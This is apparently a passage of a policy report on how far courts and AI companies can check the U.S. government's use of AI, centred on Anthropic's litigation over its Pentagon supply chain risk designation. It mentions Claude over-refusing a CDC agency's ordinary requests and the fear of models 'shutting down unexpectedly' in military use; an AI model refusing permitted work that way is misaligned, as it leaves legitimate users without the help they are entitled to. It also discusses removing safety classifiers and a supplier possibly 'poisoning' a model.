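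A narrow order protecting only the woman on the list would be easy for DHS to obey, since a programmer could quickly exclude her name and leave everyone else on it. But a class action might be easier to bring against a model than against human officials, because everyone on the protest list would be challenging the same software. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women suing Walmart over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions separately.

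Courts can act quickly when someone alerts them. On 15 March 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to bring back planes taking Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, but two planes already in the air flew on. In April lawyers learned that officials in Texas were about to deport more men under the same law. They asked the Supreme Court to intervene on a Friday evening, and it blocked the deportations shortly after midnight. In May it extended the block by a 7–2 vote. No court could act within the few minutes an automated cyberattack might take, and nobody outside the government would know to ask a court to stop it.

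The volume of cases also limits what courts can do. In July 2025 the administration adopted a new policy of detaining many immigrants without bond hearings, and detainees had to challenge it mostly one at a time. By May 2026, Politico's database, described in beSpacific's *Explore the data* (2026), held more than 11,000 rulings, more than 10,000 of them against the administration, but the policy continued. Automated enforcement could produce wrongful decisions far faster than detainees can find lawyers or judges can hear their cases.

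### The Supreme Court's emergency docket

The government can ask the Supreme Court to suspend an injunction against it during the appeal. The justices decide most such requests without oral argument and often without giving reasons, which is why critics call this the shadow docket. *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Trump administration filed its 41st application in September 2026. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Obama and George W. Bush administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

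Trump has won most of these applications after losing most of the cases below. Above the Law, a legal news site, and the Daily Beast report a study by Court Accountability, an advocacy group critical of Trump's judicial appointees. The administration won 41% of 245 district court orders, The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees’ Loyalty* reports. Above the Law (2026) puts its success rate at 45% in the appeals courts and 84% at the Supreme Court. Other counts of the Supreme Court's emergency orders are close to that:

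- Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counted 19 wins in 21 applications with clear outcomes.
- Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) counted 21 favourable orders out of 27 in the first year of the term.

These rates don't measure how often the administration acts legally. Richard Re, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg Law that they exaggerate the Court's support for the administration, because government lawyers bring it the cases they expect to win. Plaintiffs also choose trial courts that they expect to favour them. But selection may not explain all of the government's wins. The law professor Steve Vladeck thinks the most important reason for them is that the justices have stopped properly weighing the harm to each side. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*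 (2026) similarly argues that the Court now treats almost any delay to a policy as serious harm to the government.

The public often can't know exactly how the justices voted. ProPublica found a public record for only 17% of votes in the emergency cases it studied. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has defended short orders, arguing that a written opinion could lock the Court into a view before it has heard the full case. That worry is reasonable, but short orders leave trial judges guessing why the Court overruled them. If the justices suspended an injunction against the protest list without explanation, the next judge wouldn't know whether the plaintiffs had lacked standing, asked for too much or misread the Privacy Act.

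The Supreme Court granted emergency relief 21 times across all applicants in the term that ended in October 2026, down from 31 the term before (Vladeck 2026, *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*). The administration has lost important applications, including one to deploy the National Guard in Illinois. But in late September the Court, without giving reasons, again let the administration deport people to countries other than their own. It scheduled argument in that case for 9 December.

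### Does the executive obey?

A judge can hold officials who disobey a court order in contempt and fine or jail them. The president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017, but not civil contempt, which judges use to pressure people into complying.

Counts of how often officials disobey courts vary because researchers have counted different things. In July 2025 The Washington Post found that officials had been accused of defying a ruling in 57 of 165 lawsuits. NationofChange's headline, *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025), presented those accusations as proven.

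Associated Press reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of court records and found 31 lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled, in the administration's first 15 months, that it was violating an order (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked the administration's actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in a whole term under other recent presidents. Just Security used a looser test, counting any case in which a court had expressed concern about compliance, and found 34.

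These totals exclude the many immigration detention cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and a George W. Bush appointee, listed 96 orders that the government had violated in 74 cases that month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. He acknowledged that the list probably contained mistakes. By June, Just Security had found at least 740 such cases nationally. No one keeps a full public record, and Lawfare notes that some violations in New Jersey became known only because the government admitted them. A judge who ordered an agency to stop running a secret AI model would depend even more on the government to admit violations.

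The White House says it will "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". The outcomes partly support him. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy or limited the judge's response to the violation, and officials backed down in about a third of them. But a promise to comply with "lawful" rulings leaves the administration room to decide which rulings are lawful, when people must obey a court order until a higher court lifts it, even if the order turns out to be wrong.

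### Should judges defer?

Judges have often deferred to presidents on security. Rozenshtein traces this deference from President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to Trump v. Hawaii (2018), in which the Court upheld Trump's first-term travel ban 5–4. Youngstown is one exception. Another is Boumediene v. Bush (2008), in which the Court ruled 5–4 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, though some had already been there for six years.

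In 1948, four years before Youngstown, Robert Jackson made one of the best-known arguments for deference, writing that judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for foreign policy decisions. A judge sees one case and the evidence the parties bring, while the president sees intelligence from around the world and bears the consequences of acting too slowly. Voters can replace a president but not a judge with life tenure. There are also almost 700 federal trial judgeships, and it is hard to see why any one judge should be able to stop a weapons system that soldiers depend on.

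The argument for deferring to expertise is strong when officials understand something that judges don't, such as how a radar works. If an officer can't say why a model identified a house as a target, the judge has less expertise to defer to, although the military may still have good test results. Jackson's argument also concerns policy, so it gives a president little help in a dispute over whether a statute lets an agency open tax returns, which is a legal question that judges ordinarily decide.

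### The uses of AI that courts can reach

Courts check the executive most effectively when the government openly uses AI to take something from a person or company. In Idaho, the state health department used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs obtained the formula, they showed that it relied on badly flawed data, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled it unconstitutional. If a federal agency used a model to deny people benefits and told them so, they could bring much the same case. AI companies that the government punishes can also show a clear injury, as Anthropic did in its two lawsuits over the Pentagon's sanctions.

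Courts have less power over mass immigration enforcement, where they can correct individual mistakes while the policy that causes them continues. They have very little control over the use of AI models to search messages an intelligence agency already holds, or over scores that lead officials to watch someone more closely. If prosecutors use the results in a criminal trial, the defendant may be able to challenge them, but most people under surveillance never face trial.

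Courts have the least influence over the use of force abroad. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen, asked a federal judge to stop the government from killing his son. The judge ruled that the father lacked standing and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year, and in 2014 another judge dismissed the family's claim for damages. Neither judge decided whether the government was right to target him, so both cases would probably have ended the same way if an AI model had selected him.

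## The Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

Unlike the woman on the protest list, Anthropic could easily prove that the government had harmed it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The company sued in two courts. In August a trial judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished it for criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Pentagon had acted within its powers. Further appeals could still change either ruling.

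### The contracts and the two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of which the two sides agreed on. Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out the two disputed uses.

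The argument began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

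Amodei wanted the surveillance exception because he saw gaps in the law and worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On the weapons exception, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it didn't want Claude on those terms.

The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to this arrangement. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence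 that Anthropic had sought any other say in military decisions.

Hegseth's 9 January directive on "all lawful uses" terms left Michael little room to accept exceptions. The dispute also became public through newspaper reports on the negotiations and a January essay in which Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

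### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

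He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. They are a little easier to reconcile than Lin thought, because a military may badly want a tool on its own terms but refuse to depend on it under the supplier's terms. But the Pentagon later justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, and it would make no sense to force a company it suspects of sabotage to keep supplying one.

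Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

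In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts. It would also have covered Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and sell cloud computing to the military.

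Agencies obeyed within hours. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its government AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to be independent, banned Claude the next day.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a role in operational decisions, used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, before Anthropic had any chance to dispute it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest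 draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent a memo telling its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the memo to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws at once. Anthropic received a separate letter under each on 4 March, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

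Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global supply chain had left military computers open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress. The law does not let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or stop contractors from dealing with the supplier on unrelated work.

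The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it, and it covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The agency must normally notify the supplier and consider its reply before acting. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear the supplier later, as Hegseth did.

Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026). The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the two social media orders, in an ordinary trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March. Winning one case could not remove the label Hegseth had imposed under the other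 law.

### What Judge Lin decided

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Anthropic would probably prove both illegal retaliation and a lack of fair process. The order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February before either post. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude or choose another supplier by any lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

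Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held no trial because she found the important facts were not in dispute. Anthropic won three of its five claims outright and part of a fourth.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same even without the speech.

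Government lawyers made the good point that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without being punished, and that the sanctions came only after he rejected the contract term. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company a risk. She also relied on a recent court filing in which the government said it feared tampering with Claude regardless of the contract's terms. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which had offered Anthropic the chance to avoid sanctions by accepting the terms.

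The timing proves less than Lin suggests, because Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand and criticised it in the same statement. The wording of the orders is better evidence. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics, and Michael's memo gave the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. The orders also went far beyond what was needed to replace a supplier. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

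Courts usually give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this didn't apply, because being a buyer allows the government to stop buying from a company but not to organise a boycott of it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that is more lenient towards the government.

Anthropic also won its due process claim. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before publicly branding it a threat and barring it from federal work. The Pentagon could have skipped that step in a real emergency, but Lin found none. She thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use.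 By the summer, government lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and were arguing instead that it might secretly "poison" a future version.

Anthropic's third victory came under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order the boycott, though he had never withdrawn it. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress aimed that law at covert sabotage, which is quite different from a supplier openly arguing about its contract terms.

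Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. Lin inferred that the stated reasons were a pretext because Michael wrote his analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion.

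Anthropic's fourth claim was that individual agencies had no legal authority to cut it off on Trump's instructions. It won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they had taken only interim steps. It also lost against four bodies that had done nothing.

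Anthropic lost completely on the claim closest to the steel seizure case, that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin found that Anthropic had barely developed the argument. It had cited a few procurement statutes in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether a president may order the whole government to drop a supplier for a better reason and after fair notice.

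Lin cancelled the designation under the 2010 law and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the orders. She refused to delay the injunction by even a week, because the government had complied with the earlier one for five months and could not point to any harm from it.

### The D.C. Circuit sides with the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had already refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The three judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave more weight to keeping judges from managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's possible financial loss. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

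More than a dozen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, the Cato Institute, the ACLU, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein filed one too. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon.

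On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. It upheld his decision to act at once on grounds of urgency and rejected Anthropic's claims of retaliation and unfair process.

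Katsas's central worry was that AI models could fail in military use even without sabotage. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A similar but far less serious problem occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody accused the company of bad faith, but a refusal like that in combat could cost lives before anyone had time to call the company.

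Testing reduces this danger but can't remove it, because no one can test every situation a soldier might face. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A company that objects to some lawful military uses also gives the Pentagon reason to wonder how it will train its next model. The Pentagon also needed a way to keep Claude out of its contractors' products as well as its own systems, and government lawyers had told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not be enough for that.

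This argument is much stronger than the one in Michael's memo, and it would easily justify choosing another supplier. It is less convincing as a reason to single out Anthropic, because government lawyers had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and rival models also refuse requests. The contract term Hegseth demanded would not have solved the problem either, because a clause allowing all lawful uses doesn't change how a model behaves. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

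The claim of urgency is also weak. Hegseth treated the risk as too urgent to let Anthropic respond, yet he required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could fairly say it needed time to replace software its forces relied on, but it could have used a few weeks of that time to hear Anthropic's side.

The two courts disagree less than it seems about the definition of a supply chain risk, because they applied different statutes, and only the one Lin applied required evidence about a possible adversary. They do conflict on retaliation. Both courts considered the same few weeks and largely the same officials, but they came to opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its views.

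Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but that argument would support the majority, so the summary probably omits a "not". Her vote complicates a purely partisan explanation of the case, because George H. W. Bush appointed her, while Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and President Biden appointed Lin.

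Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with earlier D.C. Circuit decisions. In August the court held that the Pentagon must normally give notice before it labels a company a Chinese military business. Lin relied on that decision to hold that Anthropic, an American company, deserved the same notice.

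The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict between the two courts gives the judges another reason to take this one.

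The government's appeal of the March injunction in California was still pending in October. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, paused it in April at the government's request to wait for the D.C. Circuit. An October summary of the Northern District of California case mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment.

### Did the Pentagon comply?

From April, contractors had to follow both Lin's order, which suspended the label under the 2010 law, and the D.C. Circuit's, which left it in force under the 2018 law. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that civilian agencies could use Claude again but Pentagon contractors still could not use it on defence work.

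This makes it hard to say what obeying Lin's order meant. A government with two legal grounds for the same action can lose one in court and continue under the other. Lin wrote in August that the government had complied. But an official who removed Claude from a Pentagon computer in June might have been carrying out either the designation she had blocked or the one the D.C. Circuit had left in place, and the removal itself would not show which.

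It is unclear how far the Pentagon had removed Claude from its systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But in the summer, government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. In April, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model. At about the same time, White House officials were talking to Amodei about further work on Mythos. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

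Lin's injunction came 27 days after the first order, which is quick for a court. Anthropic didn't have to discover the most sweeping orders, because the government had posted them on social media. But by the time of the injunction, agencies had cut off access, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

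The later rulings came too late to affect the removal itself. Counting from 27 February, Lin's final judgment took 181 days and the D.C. Circuit's ruling took 210. The Pentagon's 180-day removal period ran from early March to the beginning of September, ending more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic had won there, the Pentagon would already have had the full period it had set for replacing Claude, and neither court had suggested that a judge could order it to resume using Claude.

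Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. Its actual losses are harder to judge because the injunction blocked the broadest orders and the government pointed to news reports that the company's revenue was growing.

### Punishing a critic and limiting the use of AI

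Anthropic's case can be read as a test of two different things, and it did much better on one than on the other.

The first question is whether the government can punish a company for criticising it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the most damaging sanctions, the government-wide ban and the boycott. Without it, a defense secretary could have threatened almost any large company's business with a single post. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Pentagon with a narrower but still severe punishment. If that ruling stands, a secretary who wants to exclude a troublesome supplier can use the 2018 law, claim urgency and point out that the supplier's software is unpredictable, as nearly every AI company's software is.

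The technology trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. In the California case, 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from debating how people might misuse the technology. Anthropic could afford months of litigation in two courts, but a smaller supplier might have signed. By September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received such a designation, so no one yet knows how readily the Pentagon will use it again.

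The case had much less to do with limits on how the government uses AI. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Lin's judgment describes no plan to use Claude for either. Her March injunction explicitly let the Pentagon move to another provider. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the 27 February orders. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

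Thayer agrees with Lin that the government can't end a lawsuit just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in a statement from AFPI, his think tank, he argues that a company shouldn't embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the country fights.

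Thayer's argument is a fair one against letting a supplier set military policy, but it applies less well to Anthropic, which stated its terms in advance and offered to leave if the Pentagon disliked them. The Pentagon had accepted those terms for two years and could have let the contract end. The argument also relies on the word "lawful", and a promise to use AI only lawfully rules out very little where Congress has set few limits, as with purchased data and autonomous weapons.

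If the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon may have to remove the label and start again with proper notice. It could still buy a model without those two restrictions from another company the same day.

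## How far AI companies can refuse the government

A company that objects to how the government wants to use its model can decline to sell it, write limits into the contract, add technical safeguards, or train the model to refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over contract limits. Its rivals mostly gave way on those limits, though OpenAI says it kept control of its technical safeguards. How much these measures restrain the government depends on what the company can still see and do once officials are using its model.

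### Four ways to refuse

A company's strongest option is to decline to sell, because if it hasn't supplied a model, it has nothing to monitor. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But two months later it agreed to supply Gemini, its general-purpose model, for classified work. Gemini can help with many jobs that Google would never have bid for, perhaps including writing the software for a drone swarm.

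A contract limit is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the company can sue or end the contract, but it has to find out first. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even an employee with a security clearance who noticed a breach couldn't legally describe a classified operation to a newspaper.

Technical safeguards can both detect and block forbidden uses. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a smaller program that reads requests and answers and stops those that break a rule. The company can update the classifier or cut off access if officials use the model through the company's cloud. But if the government has a copy on its own servers, it can probably remove the classifier, and the copy will keep working after the contract ends.

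The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, is partly aimed at safeguards like these. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) calls this a ban on "kill switches", which an army could reasonably want. But the ban also covers the ability to "prevent use of" a system, and a classifier that blocks surveillance requests arguably does that. An agency could approve the classifier in advance, but the government would then be choosing which limits the company may enforce.

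Training is the only one of the four that still works when the company cannot see how its model is being used, because a trained refusal is part of the model itself. It is also rather imprecise, because the model has only the information the user gives it, and an official can split a suspicious job into pieces that each look harmless.

### What companies train their models to refuse

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a soldier or official who won't cooperate with a coup. Claude is meant to judge whether power is legitimate by whether someone is gaining it through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are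 acting openly.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was less specific about coups in its 2025 versions. It ruled out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes.

Anthropic wrote its constitution for its generally available models and acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution therefore doesn't show how Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version, would respond to an illegitimate order.

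There is also no good evidence on how well such rules work. Forethought considers current methods insufficient for measuring qualities such as lawfulness and "constitutional fidelity", and wants researchers to build better tests. That will be hard, because a model's refusal to help overthrow Congress when asked outright is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real plot. The plot would probably reach it as thousands of ordinary tasks, such as drawing up a guard rota or summarising an emergency statute. If developers train the model to treat all such tasks as suspicious, it will be useless to an army that is behaving properly.

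### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

All three companies let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. The differences lie in the other clauses.

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's weapons clause is weaker than the corresponding red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each target.

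OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can reach it only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside officials. The company is "confident" that its models therefore can't power autonomous weapons, since those would need a copy on board. This argument is fairly persuasive for a small drone that has to keep flying when it loses its connection, but less so for a model in a data centre that assigns targets to a hundred drones.

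OpenAI obtained a limit on surveillance that the law doesn't provide. After a public backlash, it and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency could argue that its monitoring of Americans was accidental. It also doesn't bind the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

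OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later loosens them. That could soon matter, because the June memo gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. But the published weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without giving a date, so government lawyers could argue it means whatever the policy is at the time.

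Google accepted looser terms in late April. Its contract lists mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, as purposes Gemini "is not intended for" and "should not be used for". Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against domestic surveillance and that Google's gives none. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the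 guarantee.

Much less is public about xAI's terms. It reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work before the February ultimatum to Anthropic.

### Why one refusal matters little

By May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and Anthropic was alone in refusing. If Anthropic had refused when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, the Pentagon would have had nothing comparable. Once several rivals were available, the Pentagon lost only any advantage Claude had over the best model another company would sell it.

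The government is trying to keep that difference small. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority, Tom's Hardware reports, and the June memo directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to speed up purchases of the most advanced models from several vendors. Buying this way is sensible for any military, but it also leaves the most cautious company with very little influence over how the government uses AI.

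A joint refusal would be far more powerful, but rivals that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law, and each would gain by being the first to give in. When OpenAI announced that it had taken the contract, it told the government that it opposed the sanctions on Anthropic and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

### What the government can do about a refusal

The government's simplest response to a refusal is to stop buying from the company. The White House memo tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, even if they are only subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*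 (2026), that the memo's policies will become contract requirements.

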